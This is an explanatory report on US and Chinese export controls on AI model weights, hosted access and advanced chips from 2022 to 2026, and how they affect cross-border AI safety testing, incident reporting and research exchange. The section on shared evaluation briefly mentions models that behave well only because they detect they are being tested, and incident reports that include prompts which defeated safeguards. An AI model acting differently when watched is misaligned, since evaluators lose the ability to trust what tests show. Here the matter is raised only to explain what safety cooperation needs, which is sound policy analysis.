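# Export controls on AI models between the United States and China, and their effect on safety cooperation

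## What export controls cover and what safety cooperation requires

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to obtain a licence before any foreigner could use two of its newest models. On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) published a draft that would restrict the export of technology behind the country's most advanced AI models.

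Both measures belong to export-control law, which requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Governments wrote this law for weapons and for dual-use items, which are civilian items with military uses, such as machine tools or advanced chips. A trained AI model fits it awkwardly because the model is information. Its developer can send a foreign customer the model weights, the numbers that make up the model, and the customer can then run and alter its own copy. The developer can also offer hosted access, keeping the weights on its own computers and letting the customer use the model over the internet. It can also explain to a foreign visitor how it trained the model, or hire the visitor. Whether the law counts each of these acts as an export affects safety cooperation as well as trade, because two countries would need the same acts to test each other's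 models, warn each other of failures and do safety research together.

### When the item is information

The American definitions are more detailed than the Chinese ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs controls on civilian and dual-use goods, publishes the current definition of an export in *§ 734.13 Export*. Apart from some provisions on spacecraft, it covers sending an item out of the United States "in any manner" and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second is called a "deemed export", and the law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a Chinese engineer in San Francisco reads a controlled document, the law treats the document as exported to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that U.S. citizens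 and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, so an engineer with a green card may read the same document freely.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.15 Release* defines "release" as a foreign person's inspection of an item that reveals technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of technology or source code, in the United States or abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the statute's definition of "technology", which includes information in tangible or intangible form that is necessary for developing, producing or using something else.

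Sending model weights abroad is clearly an export, because the recipient gets the whole model. Giving weights to a foreign employee in the United States is a less clear case. The deemed-export rule covers source code, the instructions a programmer writes, but not object code, the version a machine runs. Weights resemble object code in that nobody can read them. If the law classed them as object code, a company could give them to a foreign employee in California without exporting anything. According to the Harvard Law Review, however, access to weights is probably a release of technology, so the rule would apply. BIS took the same view in January 2025 when it listed weights under entry 4E091, in which the E stands for technology.

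Teaching someone a method counts as releasing it by speech. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, guidance for university staff, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways a deemed export can occur. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published* notes that the regulations exclude whatever a university releases in a catalogue course or its teaching laboratory, so ordinary classroom teaching is safe. The exclusion does not cover a private workshop for visiting engineers.

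Export controls are hard to apply to hosted access, in which a user abroad sends prompts to a model and receives answers while the weights stay on the provider's server. For years BIS treated such access as a service. In an advisory opinion on cloud computing, BIS (2009) reasoned that a company renting out computing capacity ships no commodity, software or technology to the user, so the regulations do not cover the service and the company need not ask about its customers' nationality. A provider still needs a licence, however, if it knows that the service will directly help someone build missiles or chemical or biological weapons. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to programs that customers use on an American server without downloading them. BIS wrote that this involved no export of software, but that "there may be export of technology".

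That reservation matters more for a language model than it did for a storefront, because a model's answer can be technical know-how. The Harvard Law Review discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that a single output might count as technology if it is information necessary to develop another controlled item. On that theory, most answers would raise no legal issue but a few would be exports, and the provider would not know which until the model had written them.

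Commerce's June order went further and treated access to the model as the release. The best argument for this rests on distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If access lets a competitor extract the model's abilities bit by bit, it begins to look like a slow transfer of the model. Harvard Law Review counters that BIS itself explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. It also points out that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to source code. The wording of the regulations seems to favor the objection, because a user who sees only answers has not inspected anything that reveals the weights. But Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) recounts that Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June,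 18 days after imposing them, which leaves the question open for the next order.

Congress may settle whether Commerce can control remote access. In January 2026 the House passed a bill that would let Commerce control remote access to American goods, software or technology where the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Mayer Brown, writing in June while the bill was still pending, inferred from the bill that BIS lacked this power. Meanwhile, a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that rent computing power on a large scale to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), judges that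 the rule narrows the old position on hosted services without overturning it. The rule governs who may rent the chips and does not cover a person in Beijing who queries an American model.

Export control frameworks don't fit all the ways AI models are used, and no single rule is likely to fix that. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, quoted by the Cato Institute, describe the frameworks as made for "discrete transfers of static information between known parties". That description still fits weights on a disk, but not a model that answers anonymous users all day.

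### How the United States attaches a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main American statute on dual-use exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS has no authority over an item that is not "subject to the EAR", whoever receives it. For an item that is, BIS can require a licence because of what the item is, who will receive it or how they will use it.

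The control list covers the item itself. Its entries describe kinds of goods, software and technology and specify which destinations require a licence. Items that are subject to the EAR but match no entry are classed as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence unless the destination, recipient or use is forbidden. An entry created in January 2025 covered the weights of certain advanced models. BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally deleted the entry, which moved those weights to EAR99, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. At the end of 2026, no entry on the American control list mentions model weights.

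The Entity List is the BIS list of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled items without a licence. For many of them, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including the residual class. How far the controls extend to affiliated companies has depended on bargaining as well as law. BIS extended them to affiliates of certain listed organisations, then suspended the extension for a year in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). A safety researcher in the United States who wants to write to a colleague at a Chinese laboratory therefore has to check whether the laboratory is listed and, when the extension is in force, whether its owners are.

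Among controls on use, the most important for AI is the "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a named item or customer. Lawfare notes that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new rule would need. The government does not publish the letters. Commerce has sent them fairly often to makers of chips and chip-making equipment over sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, and a public rule often follows. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, received some in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The June order to Anthropic was also an "is informed" letter.

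The BIS letters make joint work across borders hard to plan. A company can read the control list and the Entity List in advance and plan around them, but it cannot know what a future letter will restrict, and its foreign partners may never learn that a letter exists. A wilful violation can bring up to twenty years in prison under ECRA.

### Published information and fundamental research

Two exclusions take much scientific work out of the EAR entirely, and the first covers published material. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of the regulations, unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restricting further distribution. Posting it on an open website or presenting it at a conference open to the interested public is enough. The exclusion also covers some sharing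 before publication. An author may send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, provided the author intends the material to become public if it is accepted.

An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, seems to fall squarely within this text. Published material is not subject to the EAR, so the Entity List does not apply to it either, and a listed Chinese company may download the model like anyone else. But the condition about further dissemination means that weights a developer gives only to vetted researchers, on a promise not to pass them on, are unpublished.

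BIS wrote this exclusion and can change it. The same section already denies the exclusion to two kinds of published material: certain encryption software, and computer files that a machine tool can use directly to make a gun. BIS added the clause on gun files in 2020 out of concern that anyone could download a weapon. It could follow that precedent if it had a similar concern about open weights.

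The second exclusion, in section 734.8, covers technology or software that arises during or results from fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish it. Fundamental research here means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily shared and whose researchers have accepted no restrictions on publication for proprietary or national-security reasons. A university group studying why models deceive their users would normally qualify, but a company's internal safety team often would not, because the company decides what the team may publish.

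A note to the section *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023) limits the exclusion further, stating that it does not apply to controlled technology that someone releases in order to conduct the research. Suppose an American developer lends unpublished weights to a university laboratory so that a Chinese doctoral student there can look for hidden faults in the model. The student's eventual paper would be outside the EAR, but the loan of the weights would still be subject to them. If BIS required a licence for the weights, the project would need one before it began.

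### China's two tracks

Chinese law controls technology exports by two routes, and MOFCOM handles licensing for both. The older route uses the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. MOFCOM explained how it works in answers to journalists about the October draft, which the state news agency Xinhua published as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law empowers MOFCOM to draw up the catalogue with other departments, and it has revised the list repeatedly with the science ministry since 2001. Technologies on the prohibited list cannot be exported, and those on the restricted list need a licence. For certain situations, the ministry proposes an automatic licence, granted on filing without a review.

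Regulations that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in 2001 define "technology export" broadly. The term includes licensing patents, transferring trade secrets and supplying technical services, whether through trade, investment or technical cooperation. An exporter of restricted technology needs a letter of intent from the ministry before opening substantive negotiations with the foreign side, and a licence later. A Chinese company that wanted to offer a foreign institute a restricted model for testing could therefore need permission before discussing the terms.

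The ministry's test for AI models is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, with an automatic licence where the risk is fairly controllable, for instance when the company uses its own cloud servers overseas. Letting foreigners use the model through an app, a website or an API (a connection by which one program calls another) would not count as an export, nor would providing a lightweight version that runs on a customer's own device. The Chinese draft's position on hosted access matches the one BIS took in 2014 and differs from the one Commerce held for 18 days in June.

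The two countries treat publication differently. The ministry proposes to exclude technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, which resembles the American exclusion. However, Chinese developers would have to file for an automatic licence before releasing a restricted technology as open source, whereas American developers remove model weights from the controls by posting them online. The ministry describes approval as near-instant, but the government would still learn of these releases in advance, and officials could refuse them if the policy changed.

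The second track is the Export Control Law of 2020, which governs military, nuclear and dual-use items, along with other goods, technologies and services that bear on national security. MOFCOM licenses dual-use exports against its own control list. Article 2 covers the transfer of controlled items out of the country and their supply by Chinese citizens and organisations to foreign ones, so it can apply to a disclosure made to a foreigner inside China, much like the American deemed export rule. Article 12 requires a licence even for unlisted items when the exporter knows, should know or has been told by the authorities that the export may endanger national security or be used for terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. Such a notice would work much like a US "is informed" letter. The law also allows China to take reciprocal measures against a country that abuses export controls to harm Chinese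 security or interests, which the EAR have no provision for.

The October draft uses the catalogue, not the 2020 security law. A Chinese laboratory must consider more than the draft, however, because the authorities can still use the law's catch-all clause to control whatever the catalogue omits.

### Three kinds of safety cooperation

Safety cooperation here means three activities that governments, companies and researchers in different countries might do together. The activities differ in what has to cross the border, and the useful version of an activity often requires sending much more than the minimal one.

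Shared evaluation is the testing of a model's dangerous abilities or safeguards by, or together with, a body in another country, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The simplest tests need only the hosted access any customer has, which is enough to check whether the public version of a model refuses a request for a nerve-agent recipe. The evaluator needs a version without safeguards to learn whether the model could supply the recipe if someone removed them, and the developer would not normally let outsiders use such a version. An evaluator checking whether the model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested will want the reasoning logs, the text many models produce while working towards an answer. Developers tend to guard these logs, partly because a rival could train on them.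 The evaluator needs the weights on its own machines to study how the model works internally or to keep prompts secret from the developer.

Safety work comes closer to what both legal systems control as it moves from testing a model through an API to installing it. Under the Chinese draft, a foreign institute could test a restricted model through an API without a licence. It would probably need an ordinary licence to install the model, because the automatic licence seems intended for Chinese companies' own servers. Under American law, even API testing relies on BIS's old view of hosted services, which fits evaluation less well than everyday use. An evaluator testing whether a model can write code to break into computers is trying to obtain that code, and if any outputs count as controlled technology, outputs like these are the most likely to.

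The second activity is incident reporting, in which a developer or government tells a counterpart abroad that a model has failed or that someone has misused it. A bare notice gives only the model, the date and the harm. Those facts seem very unlikely to be information necessary for developing or producing anything, but the counterpart can do little with them beyond being on guard. To find out whether its own models share the fault, it needs technical details, such as the prompts that defeated the safeguard, the logs of what the model did, the training flaw that caused the failure and the repair. Some of these details describe how to attack a system, and others describe how to build one.

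The exclusion for published information doesn't help during an incident, because a responsible reporter keeps the details from the public until there is a fix. Anyone could send those details to Beijing after disclosure, but sending them earlier, when they would be most useful, may require a licence.

Research exchange involves sharing methods, code and data, and moving people between institutions. The two American exclusions protect a large share of it, and the Chinese draft likewise exempts published papers and offers automatic licences for joint research that uses resources abroad. Unpublished work can still be subject to controls, including the training recipe behind a safety technique, an internal tool for reading a model's activations, or an engineer's explanation of why the obvious approach failed. Because people carry much of this knowledge in their heads, hosting a visiting fellow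 or hiring a new employee can raise a licensing question even if publishing the resulting joint paper would not.

The published-information and fundamental-research exclusions both depend on openness, whatever the purpose of the transfer. A confidential warning about a dangerous fault therefore gets no better treatment under them than a confidential sale. A safety exemption would free defined safety work, such as testing or incident response, from a control. Controls on other technologies provide some templates for such an exemption.

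An export control can restrict more than its text covers. In June Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off the two models for everybody, including the Americans whom the order did not cover. Companies, universities and government laboratories make smaller decisions like this without announcing them, such as when a lawyer advises against a visit or an engineer leaves the useful paragraph out of an email. For each case that follows, the question is therefore which of these transfers the control stops, either through its text or through the caution it causes.

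## Chips and rare earths: controls and counter-controls, 2022 to 2026

The 2026 measures on AI models came nearly four years into a dispute over physical goods. The United States had restricted advanced chips and the machines that make them, and China had restricted metals that American factories need. The dispute provides the longest record of how each government responds when the other tightens a control, though little of it directly involves safety cooperation. Any control on models becomes part of the same dispute.

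### Chips, gallium and germanium, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 BIS began to require licences to export to China the most powerful AI chips, the computers built around them and the equipment for making such chips. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from a law-and-economics research centre, calls the restrictions unprecedented. BIS defined the controlled chips by their performance, and Nvidia soon designed versions for the Chinese market that were just below the limit.

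China's first export control that looks like a response came nine months later. On 3 July 2023 MOFCOM announced that from 1 August exporters would need a licence for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, radar and infrared optics. China produced almost all of the world's gallium. The requirement covered every destination, so the ministry could slow shipments to the United States without naming it. Beijing may have been responding to more recent Dutch controls, though. Three days before the announcement, the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, had published its own export limits after American pressure.

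The next American rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), mostly repaired the 2022 rule, extending it to the redesigned chips. It took effect on 17 November 2023. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the package as closing loopholes in the 2022 rule and adds that the press expected further updates at least once a year. On 20 October, three days after BIS released the package, China announced that it would require export licences for graphite, the main material in battery anodes.

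The fastest exchange came in December 2024. On 2 December, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. The next day, MOFCOM issued a notice that took effect immediately. Its first clause bans dual-use exports to American military users or for military use. Under the second, the ministry will in principle refuse to license sales to American buyers of dual-use goods linked to gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials, and will check graphite shipments more strictly. Under the notice, anyone in any country who passes such Chinese goods on to American buyers may also face legal action. The text, which Guangxi News's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施* (2026) reprints from the state broadcaster CCTV, cites national security and non-proliferation and does not mention the American package. The evidence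 that it was a reply is its date and the fact that it targets only the United States.

### Rare earths and the affiliates rule, 2025

President Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world's goods on 2 April 2025. China responded two days later by requiring licences to export seven of the 17 metals known as rare earths and putting 16 American organisations on its export control list, which barred dual-use exports to them. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which are used in the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. In May, Ford halted a Chicago plant for a week because it lacked magnets.

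On 30 September 2025 BIS published the affiliates rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. The rule affects research exchange more directly than any other measure in this chronology, because a Chinese partner can be restricted on account of its owners even if it is not listed itself.

China announced its broadest controls so far nine days later. *涉超硬材料、稀土、锂电池等出口管制 商务部、海关总署连发4则公告* (2025), from the Chinese financial news site 中金在线, lists four notices issued jointly by MOFCOM and the customs administration, covering superhard materials, rare-earth equipment and supplies, additional medium and heavy rare earths, and lithium batteries and their graphite anodes. Under a companion notice, foreign manufacturers would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the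 products' value. The United States had long claimed the same kind of authority over foreign chips made with American technology. The Chinese notice also put rare earths for advanced chips, and for AI with potential military uses, under case-by-case review.

Nine days is very little time to draft a system like that, so Chinese officials had probably prepared it earlier, and the affiliates rule gave them the occasion to publish it.

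### The truce

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, and their governments agreed to suspend several measures for a year. BIS suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. China paused its October controls and the listing of the 16 American organisations. It also paused the second clause of the December 2024 notice until 27 November 2026.

Most of the measures the two governments suspended were new. The affiliates rule had been in force for about six weeks, and much of the October regime had not yet taken effect. The main exception was the clause on gallium and germanium, which had been in force for eleven months. Both governments kept their older controls, with China retaining its licences for the seven rare earths and its ban on sales to American military users, and the United States retaining its chip rules.

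Both sides went on changing their controls during the truce year. In January 2026 the United States loosened its policy on the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation behind the company's best. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved applications to sell it to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. On 31 May BIS issued guidance confirming that a 2023 rule still required licences for advanced chips going to subsidiaries, anywhere in the world, of companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). On 5 August China announced tighter export controls on drones and their components, a security review of imported printers and copiers, and countermeasures against six American organisations. China Daily's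 *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) presents these measures as a response to a series of American restrictions on Chinese companies.

### November 2026: the suspensions run out

Both sides extended their suspensions. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce on 23 September, after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, as *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports. The legal notices followed in November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) stays the affiliates rule until 10 January 2027. On 9 November MOFCOM extended the pause on the October rare-earth regime to the same date, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

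China also suspended its ban on selling dual-use items to the 16 American organisations for two more months, but officials still decide on each shipment. According to a ministry spokesperson in Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), exporters must still apply to make these sales, and the ministry will license the applications that qualify.

China extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium clause on a separate timetable, from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

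The one-year truce was extended by only two months. According to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), Bessent wanted more time to see whether a larger deal was possible, and American officials had complained that China was delivering smaller quantities of rare earths than it had promised. A short extension suits a government that doubts the other's performance, because it can soon reconsider. It suits companies and universities much less, because they cannot plan a year-long research project with a Chinese partner around an ownership rule that may come back into force on 11 January.

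### The data-centre rule of 16 November

A week after those extensions, and days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, BIS released its largest new chip control of Trump's second term, a rule on renting access to chips. A Chinese company needed a licence to obtain advanced American chips, even for a subsidiary abroad, but it could rent time on the same chips in someone else's data centre in Malaysia.

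BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes that route by controlling chip shipments to data centres. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre supplying "a significant volume of computing power" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre buys chips for other customers and later starts renting them to Chinese companies on that scale, the operator must get a licence itself. Data centres that were already doing so have until about 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November. BIS will judge applications case by case.

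Morrison Foerster put the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of such chips. Operators must combine the totals for sites they have linked to work as one, and the control still applies to chips built into foreign-made equipment.

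The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. American-owned companies there are exempt if they report. A third part of the rule makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made elsewhere.

Its effect on safety work has to be inferred. Many tests of a finished model need far fewer than 760 chips, so a small Chinese safety group could in principle rent what it needs. But the limit seems to apply to the total a data centre supplies to companies from the listed countries, so an operator near the limit has a reason to turn away the next Chinese customer, even one doing safety work. BIS names one use that does not need a licence, commercial recommender systems for online shops and social media, because it considers them less of a threat, but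 it does not mention a similar exemption for model evaluation.

China protested the next day. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of interfering with scientific and technological cooperation as well as trade. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), MOFCOM threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Beijing appears to have announced none by early December.

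China's next formal step was a conciliatory one, extending its suspension of export controls on gallium and germanium in a MOFCOM notice dated 23 November and carried by Xinhua. The same day, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List. In *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told Global Times that the extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) likewise presents it as an effort to avoid escalation after the summit.

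### How retaliation works

| American move | Chinese export control that followed | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | nine months |
| 17 October 2023: wider chip rules | 20 October 2023: licences for graphite | three days |
| 2 December 2024: 140 Entity List additions, memory chips | 3 December 2024: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | one day |
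| 2 April 2025: tariffs | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths | two days |
| 30 September 2025: affiliates rule | 9 October 2025: wider rare-earth regime | nine days |
| 16 November 2026: data-centre rule | none by early December 2026 | – |

China could not retaliate with chip controls of its own because American companies do not depend on Chinese AI chips. Instead, it restricted goods that American buyers could not quickly get elsewhere. Even if mines open outside China, refineries for heavy rare earths take years to build. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* concludes that the mineral licences turned export controls into a "two-way leverage contest". The people harmed by China's response may have had no part in the original dispute. Carmakers ran short of magnets because of a tariff dispute, and in August 2026 importers of printers came under review after restrictions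 on Chinese companies.

China replied much faster after 2022, probably because it had built the legal framework by then. Once exporters need a licence for a metal, officials can stop the trade by refusing licences. MOFCOM had been licensing gallium and germanium exports for 16 months when it stopped approving sales to the United States in December 2024, so the ban needed only a short notice. Regulations that combined China's dual-use controls into one system had taken effect two days earlier.

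Controls that either side can impose this quickly are also easy to trade for concessions, which changes their purpose. A government can suspend a control for a year, extend the suspension by two months, or hint that it will let the suspension lapse. BIS justified the affiliates rule as a way to stop listed companies from using subsidiaries to escape restrictions. That reason still applied on 10 November 2025, when Washington suspended the rule because it wanted rare earths.

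Fear of retaliation can also stop a control before anyone announces it. Commerce had put off listing Megaspeed for months, and Trump defended the delay by saying that acting sooner could have caused "a blow-up with China", according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which cites CNN. Presidents rarely say this openly. But according to press reports, Commerce paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, so Nvidia's lobbying may have contributed as much to the delay as fear of retaliation.

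### How regular is the tit-for-tat?

The table lists only American moves that China may have answered, so it makes the dispute look more orderly than it was. It omits the January 2026 loosening of controls on H200 chips, which BIS did not tie to any Chinese concession. It also omits the May guidance on subsidiaries, which drew no separate reply but may have been among the restrictions China cited in August. The October 2023 rule is listed with China's reply, but the rule itself appears to have been a routine update rather than retaliation for China's gallium controls.

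The data-centre rule is the best test, because its timing wrongly suggests that it was retaliation for China's draft technology catalogue. On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM published the catalogue, which covered 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. China Money Network (2026) reports that Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, warned that Washington might soon retaliate with restrictions of its own. BIS released the rule exactly a month after the catalogue.

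Reporting suggests that the US government was divided over the rule. Commerce had resisted it for some time, while Bessent, the secretary of state and the trade representative pressed for it. When the rule came out, BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which is an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had resigned the week before after disclosures about his ties to an executive at Megaspeed, which was under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal seems to have settled the dispute in favor of the rule.

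US domestic politics will probably keep producing moves like this. According to *US Chips and China*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, the White House thinks it can shape but not stop China's technological rise, while Congress still thinks it can deny China the technology. CEPA adds that the Supreme Court has limited the president's power to impose tariffs, which may push the administration back towards export controls.

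The evidence only partly supports a tit-for-tat pattern. From late 2023 to late 2025, China imposed an export control within days after each large American move. It often did not respond to smaller moves, and a large American move in November 2026 was followed by a protest and an extended truce. Some American officials expected Beijing to wait until Trump had gone home to respond, so the last row of the table may change.

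### Rhodium's scenarios for American controls

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, which Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds published on 2 December 2026, sets out two directions for American policy. In the transactional one, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American computing power, but only through the large American cloud providers. In the strict one, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop chip smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Rhodium measures the result as the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to all computing power available to Chinese companies.

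Under the transactional policy the American lead peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and then shrinks. Strict enforcement would double the 2027 lead from 6 to 1 to 12 to 1. What happens by 2030 depends heavily on how many chips China can make for itself:

| American lead in 2030 | China struggles to expand chip production | China expands it successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
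| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The United States ends up in about the same position under strict enforcement if Chinese factories do well as it does under a transactional policy if they do badly. The choice of policy makes a very large difference only if Chinese production disappoints. This is a problem for supporters of strict controls, because opponents, including Huang, argue that controls drive China to build its own industry.

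Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies, partly because fear of Chinese retaliation will keep Washington from committing to either. It also finds that neither policy is coherent until the United States closes the smuggling routes and ends unregulated rentals, since Chinese companies will not pay for supervised access while they can get unsupervised access.

The case for strict controls rests partly on safety. Anthropic and others expect AI systems to do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and some of them think this is dangerous enough to justify slowing down. They argue that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows too, and that chip controls can slow China without its agreement. On this view, the controls are a substitute for cooperation that may never come. But they also give Beijing less reason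 to discuss limits with a government that is already imposing them. Rhodium's figures suggest that the controls could lose much of their effect by 2030.

### Where models differ from metals

Gallium gives China leverage because factories use it up, so production suffers within months when shipments stop. Model weights are not used up. A foreign company that already has a copy can keep using it after an export ban, so the ban affects only later versions.

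Developers also publish many models, and no government can recall a file from everyone who has downloaded it. China's October draft reflects this by leaving out technology that is already public. Neither country dominates AI models the way China dominates rare-earth refining. Several companies in both countries make capable models, so a customer who loses one can usually switch to another that is somewhat weaker or more expensive. Withholding a model is therefore a poor way to hurt a rival unless the model is far ahead of everything else. Hosted access is more like rare earths because the provider can cut it off within hours, but the customer can still go to a competitor.

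Safety cooperation, by contrast, depends on single suppliers, much as the trade in heavy rare earths does. An evaluator who needs to examine a particular company's unreleased model cannot use a competitor's instead, and a warning about a fault has to come from whoever found it. Withholding model access or warnings also costs a government little in lost sales, so governments could be tempted to suspend them.

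Beijing has suspended such cooperation before. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, it broke off climate talks with Washington and cancelled several military dialogues. None of the replies in the chip dispute suspended cooperation, and the presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen only days after the data-centre rule. But if Beijing is willing to answer a measure in one area by retaliating in another, a dispute over chips could end a testing arrangement that neither government objected to.

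The gallium case also makes it more plausible that China would one day refuse to grant the automatic licences in its October draft. The metal licences also looked mild in 2023, but 16 months later the ministry used them to turn away American buyers, apparently because of a dispute over chips.

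## The US rule on model weights, January to May 2025

In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, BIS put model weights on the American control list. The law firm Steptoe calls this the first export control on AI model weights. The control was a small part of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a long rule that mainly set worldwide licence requirements and national quotas for advanced chips. The rule took effect on 13 January, but companies had until 15 May to comply, and the Trump administration dropped it two days before that deadline. Nobody had to apply for a licence under it, so how it would have affected safety work can only be inferred from its text. The details still matter, partly because China's draft of October 2026 uses the same threshold.

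BIS said it singled out weights because a rival can often copy a model's design or work it out, but the design produces nonsense without the weights. Training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Anyone who gets the existing weights skips that work and can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons. A stolen copy can be sent anywhere in seconds, and nobody can get it back. BIS also argued that slowing the spread of each generation of models would give people time to understand its risks and develop protections before copies were everywhere.

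### The entry and its threshold

Entry 4E091 covered the "parameters" (every value learned in training) of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. That count included fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, but not collecting and sorting data. Sending the parameters to any country required a licence.

BIS based its threshold on the number of operations used to train a model because that number roughly indicates how capable the model will be, and developers budget it in advance. BIS promised to consider better measures if they appeared. It didn't set the threshold lower because weaker models were already on computers around the world and foreign companies offered comparable ones.

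Entry 4E091 covered only model weights. The rule put no new restrictions on hosted access, and the entry would not have applied if a developer had sent a foreign government the prompts and logs from an incident.

### Counting the operations

The rule demonstrates the count on a very simple network, a single layer with N parameters. For each piece of training data, the network multiplies by every parameter and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter, or 2N. Training then works backwards to find how each parameter should change. This takes another 4N, because the computer has to trace the error both to the layer's inputs and to its parameters. The total is 6N for each piece of data, so for D pieces:

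training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

In a language model the pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words.

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold. A model of that size would reach the threshold with about 41 trillion training tokens.

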